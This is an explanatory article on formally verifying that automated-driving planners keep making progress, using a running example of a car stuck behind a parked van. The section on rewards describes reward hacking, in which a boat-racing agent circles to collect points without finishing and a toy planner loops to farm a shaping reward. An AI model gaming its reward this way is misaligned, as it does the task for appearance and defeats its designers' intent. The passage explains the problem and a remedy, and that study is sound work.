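# Verifying that a driving planner keeps making progress: safety, reachability and liveness properties

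## Planners, runs and the two kinds of property

In mid-December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi in Scottsdale, Arizona, drove in circles round a car park with a passenger who had a flight to catch (Los Angeles Times, *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport*, 2025).

An automated vehicle's planner is the software that chooses its manoeuvres or path from data about its surroundings. Computer scientists call a requirement that something never happens, such as the vehicle hitting a pedestrian, a safety property, and a requirement that something eventually happens, such as the vehicle reaching its destination, a liveness property. To verify a planner is to establish that it has such properties by proof or exhaustive computation, rather than by a good driving record alone. Most of the effort has gone into safety. Progress is a less familiar problem, but it does arise in practice.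 *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) reported that residents of an Atlanta neighbourhood were complaining in May 2026 of empty Waymos circling their cul-de-sacs.

### What a planner receives and returns

Driving software usually has several layers, and *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four. Route planning treats the road network as a graph, with a weight on each stretch of road, and finds the route to the destination with the lowest total weight. A behavioural layer picks the local driving task, such as following the lane, changing lanes, or stopping at the line and waiting for a turn. Motion planning converts that task into a path or trajectory that the vehicle can physically follow, and feedback control adjusts the steering, throttle and brakes to correct deviations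 from it. According to the survey, the borders between the layers are blurred. "Planner" here means the behavioural and motion-planning layers unless the context shows otherwise.

According to *Planning component design*, a document for the open-source driving platform Autoware, that platform's planning component, for example, receives a map, the vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration, the objects and obstacles detected by the sensors, the state of the traffic lights and a destination. It outputs turn signals and a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations that usually covers ten seconds at intervals of 0.1 seconds. Inside the component, the route is a sequence of lane identifiers, as Autoware's *Planning* specifies, and the behavioural layer passes on an approximate path, a maximum speed and the area in which the vehicle may drive. The component uses hand-written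 rules by default, but a user can switch to a learned planner, which produces the same types of output.

Each ten-second trajectory can be smooth, lawful and free of collisions even if the sequence of trajectories never brings the vehicle closer to its destination. Nobody can find that fault by inspecting trajectories one at a time.

### States, runs and the closed loop

We use one small example throughout. A delivery van is stopped in its lane on a two-way street, and an automated car has stopped behind it. To pass, the car must spend five seconds in the oncoming lane. Its planner works in a six-second cycle in which it waits for four seconds, signals for two, and then checks the road. If the next oncoming car is at least five seconds from the van, the automated car pulls out. Otherwise the planner cancels the signal and starts the cycle again. An oncoming car passes the van every six seconds,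 and at the planner's first check the next one is three seconds away.

A state is a snapshot of everything that affects what happens next. While the car in the example is waiting, two numbers are enough to describe the state: the planner's place in its cycle and the time until the next oncoming car. Each has six possible values when counted in whole seconds, so there are 36 waiting states. A run is one complete, infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂, .... Real journeys end, so Alpern and Schneider (1985) repeat the final state forever in *Defining Liveness*, the paper that gave the field its standard definitions. A car parked at its destination therefore also has an infinite run.

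A policy is a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps each observation to an action. "Pull out if the next oncoming car is at least five seconds away" is a policy, and so is "stand still at a stop line". A car that followed only the second rule would never leave the line, so a planner usually needs some memory as well. Here it has to record that the car has already stopped before it can start again.

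A planner's choices affect its next input. The car moves, other drivers react, the sensors register a new scene, and the planner chooses again, forming a closed loop. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, describes two such loops in Autoware: an outer loop that runs from perception through planning and control to the vehicle and back, and an inner one between the controller and the vehicle alone. Progress is a property of the whole loop, so it makes little sense to ask whether the planner gets past the van without specifying how the oncoming cars behave. For the same reason, König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, checked an industrial motorway planner from Bosch and Cariad only together with a model of the surrounding traffic.

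### Safety, liveness and reachability

Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Their definitions of safety and liveness depend on whether a finite initial part of a run can show that the run violates the property.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
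- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatever has at least one continuation that lies in P.

"The car never hits anything" is a safety property. If a run violates it, the violation happens at an identifiable moment, the impact, and nothing later in the run can undo it. "The car eventually passes the van" is a liveness property. However long the car has waited behind the van, a gap may still appear, so only an infinite run in which the car waits in every state violates the property.

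Waymo told the newspaper that the passenger on the Scottsdale ride lost about five minutes and then reached his destination, so the ride did not violate "the car eventually arrives". It failed something closer to a deadline, which is a different kind of requirement. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists "reach destination in at most 10 min" among rules that express eventuality. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, though, it is a safety property, because once ten minutes have passed without arrival, nothing the car does later can undo the violation.

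A safety property in the formal sense also need not concern danger. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety property, although changing lanes is often acceptable. Most of the papers they surveyed specify only safety properties, and a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies many such specifications.

The simplest safety properties are invariants, conditions that hold in every reachable state, where a state is reachable if some run from a permitted start contains it. "At least two metres from any pedestrian" could be one. Not every safety property is an invariant. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of an online guide to a specification language, describes two servers that take turns going offline, so that one of them is online in every state but neither stays online throughout. This sequence violates the requirement that at least one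 server never goes down, even though no single state in it is bad. Similarly, a car going out of turn at an all-way stop can't be identified from a single view of the junction, because the order of arrival determines whether it should have waited.

A set of states is reachable from a starting state if some run leads from that state into the set. Safety often reduces to reachability, since "the car never collides" means that no collision state is reachable. For progress, liveness requires every run to get to the far side of the van, whereas reachability requires only that some run does. Usage varies in the literature. Ishii uses "liveness" for a formula asserting that some execution of the model reaches the target, which is reachability as defined here. Readers should therefore check whether a proof of "liveness" covers all runs or shows only that some run reaches the target.

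Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule in Mehdipour and colleagues' survey says that a car must stay below 25 mph until it reaches the sign at the end of a work zone. A car can break this rule by speeding before the sign, or by staying below 25 mph but never reaching the sign. The safety part of the rule is "the car never goes 25 mph or more before the sign", and the liveness part is "the car eventually reaches the sign".

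The published proof uses topology, but the idea takes only a few lines to explain. For any property P, let S be the set of runs that never reach a moment after which P is impossible to satisfy. S is a safety property and contains P. Some runs in S may still fail P, even though P remains possible at every moment. Let L be the set of all runs except those. Then P is the intersection of S and L. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning of a run has a continuation in L. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

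The distinction matters in practice because safety and liveness need different proofs. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues prove safety with a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. They prove liveness with a ranking function, a quantity that must keep falling but cannot fall forever.

### When a repeated state proves a loop

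A finite record by itself never refutes a liveness property, because the definition lets any states follow the record, including states that no real car could bring about. If we also know how the system moves, we may be able to rule out every continuation that satisfies the property, and so refute it.

Suppose the closed loop is deterministic, so each complete state determines the next: sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ). If the state at step i recurs at a later step j, the states at i + 1 and j + 1 are also equal, as are all the pairs after them, so the system repeats the steps from i to j for ever. A progress event is whatever counts as progress in the scenario, here passing the van. If no progress event occurs in the repeated steps, none will occur later, and the system is in a non-rewarding loop.

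When the planner first checks whether it can pass the van, the next oncoming car is three seconds away, which is too close. Six seconds later, the planner is at the same point in its cycle and the next oncoming car is again three seconds away. The complete state has repeated, so the automated car will wait there forever. The road is clear for long enough during one second in every six, just after an oncoming car has gone by, but the planner never checks during that second. Because there are only 36 waiting states, any run of this system that fails to pass the van must repeat a state within 36 steps.

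If the oncoming cars come every seven seconds instead, the first check finds the next car three seconds away, the second four seconds and the third five, so the automated car pulls out twelve seconds after the first check. A film of only the automated car would show the same thing in both cases up to the second check, a stationary car with its signal going on and off, because the film leaves out the part of the state that differs.

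Real vehicles have a lot of such hidden state. Ishii notes that Autoware's speed controller filters its velocity error and computes derivatives from past values, so the present position and speed do not determine its next command. Other road users have intentions that a planner can only estimate, and Paden and colleagues report that several research groups explicitly model pedestrians' intentions as unobserved quantities. A planner may also count its failed attempts and call a remote operator after the tenth. The car behind the van would then look stuck for about a minute before getting help, because the count makes each round a new state. A car can also wait forever without its complete state ever recurring, if that state includes a counter that keeps rising but affects nothing. When chance or free choice is involved, a repeated state shows only that the loop can continue, since the next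 driver may leave a larger gap.

Software that has passed a formal check can still contain loops of this kind. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) automatically generated supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next high-level action, from logical specifications. Some supervisors met their specification but entered cycles from which the robot could not reach its goal. This happened because a specification could permit repeated failures or rest on assumptions that do not always hold. The group's auditing tool therefore runs a separate check for such cycles and for deadlocks, states in which the system has no move left. Deadlock is easier to identify than livelock, in which the system keeps moving without making progress and never reaches such a final state. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property.

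### Testing and verification

Testing executes the planner, on the road or in a simulator, so it covers only a sample of the planner's runs. Verification covers all the runs of a model of the closed loop. What a single test can prove or disprove depends on the property. One collision disproves a safety property, and one successful pass proves that passing is reachable. A test that stops while the car is still waiting neither proves nor disproves liveness, unless a repeated-state argument applies.

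Suppose a simulator places the oncoming cars at a regular spacing between seven and twelve seconds. The planner gets past the van in every run, whatever the starting moment, so even a million runs would show no failure. A verifier whose model also allows a spacing of six seconds finds the loop. Its advantage comes from the wider range of spacings in the model rather than from the use of proof. A verifier restricted to seven to twelve seconds would correctly prove progress, but only for a street on which cars never come six seconds apart.

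König and colleagues' work shows this trade-off on an industrial scale. Their model checker, a program that searches all the behaviour of a model for a violation, found relevant faults in intermediate versions of the Bosch and Cariad planner during development. The model assumed perfect sensing and perfect execution of every command. The stated purpose was to cover more unsafe situations than test drives and simulation do, not yet to argue for absolute correctness. Ishii addresses the gap between model and vehicle software by proving properties of a simplified controller, then checking recorded simulation runs for moments when the real controller departs from the model's assumptions. This second step is a form of testing. Koren, Lee, Kochenderfer and two co-authors (2020) observe that autonomous systems are often too complex to verify formally, which leaves engineers to treat the system as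 a black box and search a simulated environment for disturbances that make it fail.

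## Writing the requirement so that it can be checked

To test or prove a requirement, we must be able to tell whether any given run satisfies it. "The planner never enters a non-rewarding loop" is not yet precise enough for that. Translating it into logic shows that it is a liveness property, but the word "never" makes it sound like a safety property, so an engineer might reasonably use a tool that checks only safety.

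### The passing example in exact form

To write a requirement that can be checked, we need a more exact description of the car behind the delivery van. In the version with a six-second cycle, oncoming cars arrived at fixed intervals. We now count steps instead of seconds, allow any pattern of oncoming traffic, and have the planner edge out before it commits to passing. The planner has four modes: W (wait), N (nose out), P (pass) and D (done). D is the progress event. The variable g is 1 if the oncoming lane has a gap and 0 if it does not. At each step the planner reads g and changes mode as follows.

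| Mode now | Next mode if g = 1 | Next mode if g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| W | N | W |
| N | P | W |
| P | D | D |
| D | W | W |

Every run starts in W. After D the car comes up behind the next parked van, and the row of vans is endless. The value of g is free at each step, meaning that neither the planner nor the earlier traffic determines it. Four modes and two values of g make eight states. If there is a gap at every step, the car cycles through W, N, P and D forever, passing a van every four steps. If there is never a gap, it stays in W.

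### Always, eventually and next

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs. Mehdipour and colleagues list its ingredients: statements that are true or false in a state, such as "the car is in mode D", the usual "and", "or" and "not" (¬), and temporal operators. Three of these operators are enough to begin with. At position i of a run,

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at position i + 1;
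- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at position i or at some later position;
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at position i and at every later position.

A system satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the start of every run.

The order of the operators changes the meaning. F D means that the car passes at least one van. G F D means that, from any position in the run, D will occur again, so the car passes infinitely many vans. F G D means that the car eventually stays in mode D forever, which this planner cannot do.

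Whether the car is in a non-rewarding loop depends on everything it does afterwards, so we cannot label certain states "loop" and write "never enters a non-rewarding loop" as G ¬loop. The state "W, no gap", for example, occurs both in runs that wait forever and in runs that reach D four steps later. Instead, we write that from some point on D never happens again, F G ¬D, and negate it. "Not eventually" is the same as "always not", so ¬F G ¬D becomes G ¬G ¬D. "Not always not D" is the same as "eventually D", so this simplifies to G F D.

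F G ¬D also covers endless waiting in which no state repeats, as with the rising counter. That cannot happen in the example, because only six of the eight states lie outside D, so any seven successive states outside D must include a repeat.

G F D and F G ¬D are both liveness properties, although each is the negation of the other, because any finite record of the drive can be extended to satisfy either one. The car may keep passing vans forever, which satisfies G F D, or wait forever behind the next one, which satisfies F G ¬D.

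Hardware designers use the same form of requirement. *A Type System for Communication-Safe Hardware Design* (2026) calls a design live if every fair infinite execution visits each of a chosen set of progress markers infinitely often. A shuttle bus would need both G F A and G F B, because it could satisfy G F A alone by circling stop A. The definition also requires infinitely many clock ticks, which excludes a design that stays busy forever within one clock cycle.

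### What other requirements lose

**Eventual arrival.** F D is enough for a single trip. If D stands for "parked at the destination" and the final state repeats for ever, F D and G F D are equivalent. They differ on the street with many vans, because a car that passes one van and then waits for ever behind the second satisfies F D but not G F D. Control engineers sometimes require the system to stay at the goal as well as reach it. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) defines liveness as coming within a tolerance ε of the goal and remaining there, which has the form F G. That suits a parking manoeuvre, but not a car that has to leave D to reach the next van.

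**Progress within k steps.** Write F≤k D for "D now or within the next k steps". Like the ten-minute deadline, G F≤k D is a safety property, because any k + 1 successive states without D violate it. The large practical advantage is that tools that can only search for bad states can check it. *ProbGuard* (2025), which formalises traffic laws with deadlines of this kind, adds a monitor that moves to a permanent violation state when a deadline passes unmet, so a tool only has to check whether a run reaches that state.

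Choosing k is difficult. If g is free, no value works, because the oncoming lane can stay full for longer than any k, so a bound on progress requires a bound on the traffic. Suppose that a gap lasting two steps begins at least once in every ten successive steps. Then D is never more than twelve steps away, but it can be exactly twelve away, so a limit of eleven would fail a car that took the first usable gap. A limit of a thousand would not fail that car, but it would allow a lot of pointless waiting. Systems that monitor a vehicle on the road have to accept some such limit, because they never have an infinite run to check.

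A **reach-avoid** requirement combines arrival with safety, using the operator U ("until"). φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and that φ holds at every step before then. Mehdipour and colleagues' example is a car that slows down for a pedestrian on the road until she reaches the pavement. For the van, the formula is (¬collision) U D. It doesn't restrict what happens after D first holds, so a van that then stalls or even crashes still satisfies it.

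Repeating the goal fixes this. Wang and Zhu, in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, write requirements in a small language with the words "achieve", "ensure" and "repeat". One of their simulated agents must reach a particular room and then visit four others in a loop forever, without touching a wall. In this language, the car's requirement would be to repeat "achieve D" while ensuring no collision.

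Branching-time logic describes the tree of possible futures instead of single runs. The formula AG EF D means that from every reachable state (AG), at least one continuation leads to D (EF). Our planner satisfies it without any assumption about traffic, because two gaps in a row would always get the car past. The car may still wait for ever, because the formula requires only that such gaps be possible.

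A planner can also have a way out and never take it. Suppose the model allows the planner to wait in W even when there is a gap. AG EF D still holds, even though the planner may choose to wait every time. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes this kind of robot fault, which it calls "paralysis". Each time the robot replans, doing nothing for one more tick scores slightly better than committing to either of two nearly equal routes, so the robot never moves even though both routes stay open. One possible cause is the lack of a rule that makes the robot stick to its choice.

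The formula is still worth checking. If it fails, there is a state from which the planner cannot make progress whatever the traffic does, so adding an assumption about gaps will not fix the problem.

*Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) requires a car to reach a sequence of goal regions, such as lanes and stopping areas, without a collision. The decision maker keeps the car in states from which some sequence of steering and speed commands would take it through all the remaining regions. If traffic makes the next region unreachable, for example by jamming the turning lane, the decision maker switches to a backup route. For the car to arrive, a separate motion planner must also find and follow such a trajectory. The proof assumes that the other components work normally and that the final goal can be reached from any mode, if necessary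 by a new route.

### Assumptions, and the waiting they excuse

If g is unconstrained, G F D fails because the oncoming lane may never clear, which has nothing to do with the planner. The requirement therefore takes the form A → G F D, where A is an assumption about the traffic. We consider three candidates for A.

- No assumption. The traffic may do anything.
- G F g. Gaps appear again and again.
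- G F (g ∧ X g). Again and again there is a gap that lasts for two successive steps.

An oncoming lane that is clear at every other step satisfies G F g but not G F (g ∧ X g). Only G F (g ∧ X g) is enough to guarantee that this planner makes progress.

Computer scientists call such statements fairness assumptions. They guarantee that something recurs, but not when. Their effect depends on what they are attached to. *A Type System for Communication-Safe Hardware Design* lets a designer mark a branch in the program as fair, and the analysis then considers only executions that take both sides of the branch infinitely often, or neither. If we marked the check in mode N as fair, we would assume that a car that keeps nosing out will repeatedly find a gap at the moment it does so. This would exclude by assumption the failure in which gaps come only while the car is still in W. An assumption about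 g alone describes the road, so somebody can compare it with traffic counts.

The choice of A also determines when the car is allowed to wait. In *ProbGuard*, the car should start within 100 time units whenever the light is green and there are no obstacles. At a red light this condition is false, so a stationary car doesn't violate the requirement.

Read literally, though, the rule requires the car to start within 100 units even if the way becomes blocked in the meantime. If a pedestrian steps out one unit after the light turns green and stays for 150, the car that waits for her breaks the rule. We could reword it as "starts, or the way becomes blocked, within 100 units". But then a car that meets a pedestrian every 90 units never has to start, however long the way is clear in between.

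The same choice arises with the unbounded formulas. F G g → G F D requires the car to make progress only if the lane eventually stays clear forever, which doesn't happen on a busy street. G F g → G F D requires progress if gaps keep recurring, even if each lasts a single step, which is too short for this planner to pass. When the condition is that an action is possible and the conclusion is that it happens, these patterns are called weak and strong fairness respectively. The assumption G F (g ∧ X g), that gaps of at least two steps keep recurring, is weaker than F G g and stronger than G F g.

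An assumption that no run satisfies also makes the requirement true, whatever the planner does, because A → G F D holds in every run in which A is false. Suppose an engineer assumes G F g, but the traffic model sends a car past every three seconds and a gap has to last five seconds. Then g is 0 throughout, no run satisfies the assumption, and the tool reports a proof for any planner, even one that never moves the car. The property is then said to hold vacuously. A simple precaution is to use the tool to find at least one run that satisfies the assumption.

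That precaution is not sufficient if the planner can make the assumption fail. For example, some runs satisfy the assumption G F (N ∧ g), which means that the lane is clear infinitely often while the car is nosing out. But a planner that never leaves W makes the assumption false, and so meets the requirement without passing anything.

Conner and colleagues, who generate robot supervisors from assumptions and guarantees, check whether a supervisor could win by forcing its surroundings to break an assumption. They remove the supervisor's other obligations, replace its goal with "false", and test whether it can still win. Since "false" can never be achieved, any winning strategy must break an assumption. Their specification format allows this because recurring assumptions may mention the supervisor's own outputs. In six comparisons across four kinds of task, only one way of stating the goal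 produced executable supervisors every time, and it needed no extra memory of unfinished actions. The alternative relied on fair outcomes for retried actions, and with that memory it could produce the cycles described earlier.

### Planners that never move

A car that stays in W forever, like the car that never leaves its parking space, breaks no rule against collisions, speeding or crossing the centre line. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) first called a driving policy live if at least one pattern of movement complies with it, then observed that a policy which moves no car passes that test.

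They therefore suggested two further conditions. First, every car's position along the road must eventually exceed any given value, which is G F progress in continuous form. Second, at any time there must be a later period in which all the cars are moving, because otherwise a policy that moves one car at a time would qualify. They thought such conditions should be chosen through experience or simulation, outside the formal work.

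Roboticists call the practical form of this the freezing robot problem. *L2B* (2020) describes how, above a certain crowd density, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. One cause, according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), is that cautious predictions of where each person might go together cover every path. Better prediction alone does not solve the problem, because even a robot that knew each pedestrian's exact trajectory could freeze if its planner had no model of how people and robots make room for each other. The variable g also leaves out this interaction, since the oncoming drivers in the example never react to the front of the car in their lane.

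Freezing remains a problem for learned planners. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists several remedies for planners trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with numerical rewards. One method predicts pedestrians' paths and marks zones where the robot is likely to freeze, so that it can avoid them. Others reward bolder movement or coordinate the robot with the congestion around it. These measures make freezing less likely but don't aim to rule it out. In driving, *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026) improved on collisions and on leaving the road, but sometimes made less progress than a baseline planner called PlanT, mainly because it was too cautious, particularly at intersections.

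### Rewards collected in a loop

Rewarding a learned planner for progress during training may not ensure that it keeps making progress, because a policy may be able to collect the reward forever without making any. The reward in training is a number that a designer attaches to events, whereas in "non-rewarding loop" the word refers to the progress event itself.

OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case. Their agent played a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

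The passing example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a designer tries to make a planner less cautious by giving it 2 points for nosing out and 1 point for reaching D, and the planner can go back from N to W. Going back and forth between W and N earns 2 points every two steps, while passing vans earns 3 points every four steps, so the planner scores higher by never passing.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. The factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Suppose γ = 1, Φ(W) = 0 and Φ(N) = 2. Nosing out still adds 2 points, but withdrawing now subtracts 2, so the loop between W and N adds nothing. With γ = 1, the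 extra rewards sum to zero around any closed loop.

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the discounted extra rewards over an infinite run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best.

The guarantee goes no further than that. If the original reward function penalizes the risk of passing more than it rewards D, waiting forever remains the best policy, with or without the potentials. Training may also fail to find the best policy. Wang and Zhu add that a temporal requirement is met or violated over a whole trajectory, so it is hard to decide which individual actions to credit. They therefore verify the trained policies separately.

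### Traffic rules and arrival in one specification

Traffic law adds many requirements. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys work that expresses German rules and the Vienna Convention in LTL and its timed variants, along with methods that relax lower-priority rules when a car cannot obey them all. *SanDRA* (2025) combines each driving action planned by a large language model with formal versions of German rules, such as the duty to keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

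*SanDRA* uses a version of LTL for finite sequences, which changes the meaning of progress formulas. On a finite sequence, G F D holds exactly when the last state is D, because no state follows it. An engineer who applies the formula for infinite runs to a ten-second plan therefore requires every plan to end in D.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) ranks progress and safety in a single list. It formalises 19 objectives, and the one for progress again sets a deadline, requiring the car to get entirely inside a target region before the simulation ends. The default ranking puts avoiding collisions near the top and progress and comfort at the bottom.

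This ranking gives the wrong answer for the parked van. To pass it, the car has to leave the correct side of the road, which breaks a higher-ranked rule. A car that waits for ever breaks only the progress rule, so it ranks better. Chang and colleagues intend users to adapt the ranking, and give the example of an ambulance that may drive against the traffic. An ordinary car behind a parked van also needs an exception.

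Chang and colleagues also had to leave the progress and comfort rules out when they tested their ranking against people's preferences, because of limitations in the dataset. The ranking agreed with people's preferences between trajectories in about 81% of cases across 92 scenarios, while individual annotators agreed with the majority view about 84% of the time. When they reworded a rule to test only whether the car's centre was on the correct side, instead of its whole outline, 69 of the preferences changed. A car in mode N, with one corner over the line, breaks the rule if its whole outline is tested but obeys it if only its centre is.

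Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced in 2017, starts from collisions alone. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains an RSS rule as a pair. The first part is a condition that the car can check from present positions and speeds. The second is a "proper response", a way of driving that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition holds and the other road users behave responsibly. For a car following another in one lane, the condition is that the distance between them exceeds

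max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its comfortable braking rate and B is the front car's emergency braking rate. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers if it accelerates throughout the response time and then brakes. The last term is the front car's stopping distance. With Hasuo's example values (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s²), two cars at 15 m/s need about 21 metres between them.

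The proper response is to brake, typically to a halt. A car stopped more than 14 centimetres behind a stationary van meets the condition and can go on meeting it forever. Roohi and colleagues found that the original wording was even stricter, because a rear car that had braked to a full stop in a dangerous situation could never move forward again. They dropped that clause from their version. Later extensions do not necessarily add a goal either. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still sorts situations into safe and dangerous by distance.

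*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) adds the requirement that the car reach its goal. In its main example, a car has to cross two lanes of traffic and stop at a given point on the hard shoulder. A rule now connects a starting condition, a proper response, a goal that holds when the response ends, and a safety condition that holds throughout.

Engineers derive the starting condition by working backwards from the goal, as Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) describe in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. On the shoulder, a car travelling at speed v and braking at rate b needs at least v²/(2b) metres to reach the stopping point, or 50 metres at 20 m/s and 4 m/s². The preceding lane change must therefore end at least that far from the stopping point, and must also keep a safe distance from the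 car ahead. These requirements determine the condition for starting the lane change, and that condition becomes part of the goal for the manoeuvre before it.

*Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023) demonstrates the difference by comparing an existing controller on its own, with the original RSS rules as a safeguard, and with the goal-aware rules. In one scenario, the controller cut in dangerously on its own and never reached the shoulder under the original rules. Under the goal-aware rules, it braked, merged behind another vehicle and stopped where it should. In a second scenario, all three versions arrived, and the goal-aware one was faster because it accelerated and merged in front. The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) attributes the original rules' failure to short-sighted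 collision avoidance, which left the car stuck in its lane. Each driving scenario needs its own rule, and the institute estimates that a complex one takes a few weeks' work.

These rules guarantee a reach-avoid property for a single manoeuvre. If the starting condition holds, the car reaches the shoulder safely, but the rules do not guarantee that the condition will ever hold. For the parked van, a goal-aware rule could show that the car completes the pass once a long enough gap has opened, but G F D would still depend on such gaps recurring. The pull-over derivation that Kobayashi and colleagues use also assumes that the three surrounding cars keep a constant speed, so it does not guarantee arrival if a driver speeds up to close the gap.

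## Modelling the planner and the traffic around it

The table of four modes cannot produce a run by itself because it does not determine the next value of g, which has to come from a model of the road. A complete model describes the planner's logic, the vehicle's motion, the other road users, the sensors and the passage of time. The van example makes a simple choice for each. The car completes every manoeuvre it starts, the planner always reads g correctly, and the car and the traffic both move once per step. Any of these simplifications can hide a real loop or create one that no real car could enter.

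### Joining the planner and the road

The table gives the next mode, δ(m, g), and E(m, g) is the set of values that g may take next. The composed system has states (m, g) and can move from (m, g) to (δ(m, g), g′) for any g′ in E(m, g).

If E always contains both 0 and 1, each of the eight states has two successors, which makes 16 transitions. This free choice represents everything other drivers might do, such as braking, turning off or speeding up to close a gap. The model does not have to include the reasons for these actions or their probabilities, because a checker follows both values of g from every state.

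Suppose instead that a gap appears at every other step, so E(m, g) = {1 − g}. From (W, 1) the car noses out just as the gap closes, which puts it in (N, 0). It then returns to (W, 1), so these two states form a non-rewarding loop.

SPIN, a widely used open-source model checker, composes models differently. It combines separate processes, written in its input language Promela, into one automaton in which, by default, one process moves at a time. *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving* (Chandler, 2025) gives an example with two processes that share a variable whose value is 1. Each process checks that the value is 1, then one adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. This program has six possible runs, and in four of them both processes pass the check before either changes the variable. A planner has the same problem if it checks that a gap in traffic is open and the gap closes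 before the car starts to move. Moving one process at a time also allows runs in which the planner moves forever and the traffic never does. Real traffic doesn't behave this way, so the modeller has to exclude those runs or make both parts move together.

### Overtaking on a grid

Pagojus, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning*, used SPIN to plan overtakes for a simulated car on a straight rural road with two-way traffic, modelling everything as a single process. Their model divides the road into 21-metre cells and time into three-second steps, so a car at the default speed of 25.2 km/h advances one cell per step. The automated car keeps a fixed position on the grid and the others move relative to it. An oncoming car comes two cells closer per step if the automated car drives at the default speed, or three if it accelerates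 and covers two cells itself.

At each step the automated car may drive on, accelerate, brake or change lanes. The researchers gave SPIN the formula ¬F p, which says that the car never completes an overtake without a crash. A counterexample is therefore a run in which the car does complete one, and the simulated car carries out the actions in that run. SPIN normally returns the first counterexample it finds, which may include pointless lane changes, so the researchers ordered the options so that it would find sensible plans first.

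In this search, only the automated car's moves can vary, and every other car moves one cell per step. If the other cars' moves could vary too, SPIN could return a run that works only because an oncoming driver happens to stop, which the automated car cannot control. When verifying a finished planner, the planner's code determines its actions, and it is the traffic that can vary. Smith, Holzmann and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used SPIN for verification by expressing a planner's input model in Promela and checking that the possible plans have the desired properties.

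### When a proof about the model covers the real car

A 21-metre cell is coarse enough that the automated car may have up to three seconds more or less to finish overtaking, depending on where the oncoming car is within its cell. A model that merges these positions can still support a proof if it is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. Any property that holds on every run of such a model also holds on every run of the real system.

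*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that ensure the model's runs include all the real ones. Every real state must belong to a cell, and every real starting state to a starting cell. Whenever the real system can move from a state in cell A to a state in cell B, the model must have a transition from A to B. We can then trace any real run through the model step by step. We must also translate the property cautiously, so that a cell counts as part of the goal only if all its states are goal states, and as unsafe if any of them is unsafe. In *Applying model checking to agent-based learning systems*, Kirwan (2014) proved an abstraction of a learning robot sound using a simulation relation, which matches each step of the detailed model to a step of the abstract one.

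The rule does not work in reverse, because a counterexample in the larger model may be a false alarm. Extra caution can also remove good options. Because the oncoming car's position was uncertain, Pagojus and colleagues treated the cells on either side of it as a danger zone that the automated car could not enter. After passing one vehicle, the automated car sometimes had room to brake and drop back behind it, but the danger zone ruled this out and made a crash inevitable in the model. The researchers had to add a second model, without the danger zone, for such emergencies.

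Modelling continuous motion also requires working out which cells a vehicle can reach in one step. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, calculate where the centre of a cell moves and draw a region around that point large enough to contain everywhere the rest of the cell could go. The resulting model includes every possible transition and may include some impossible ones.

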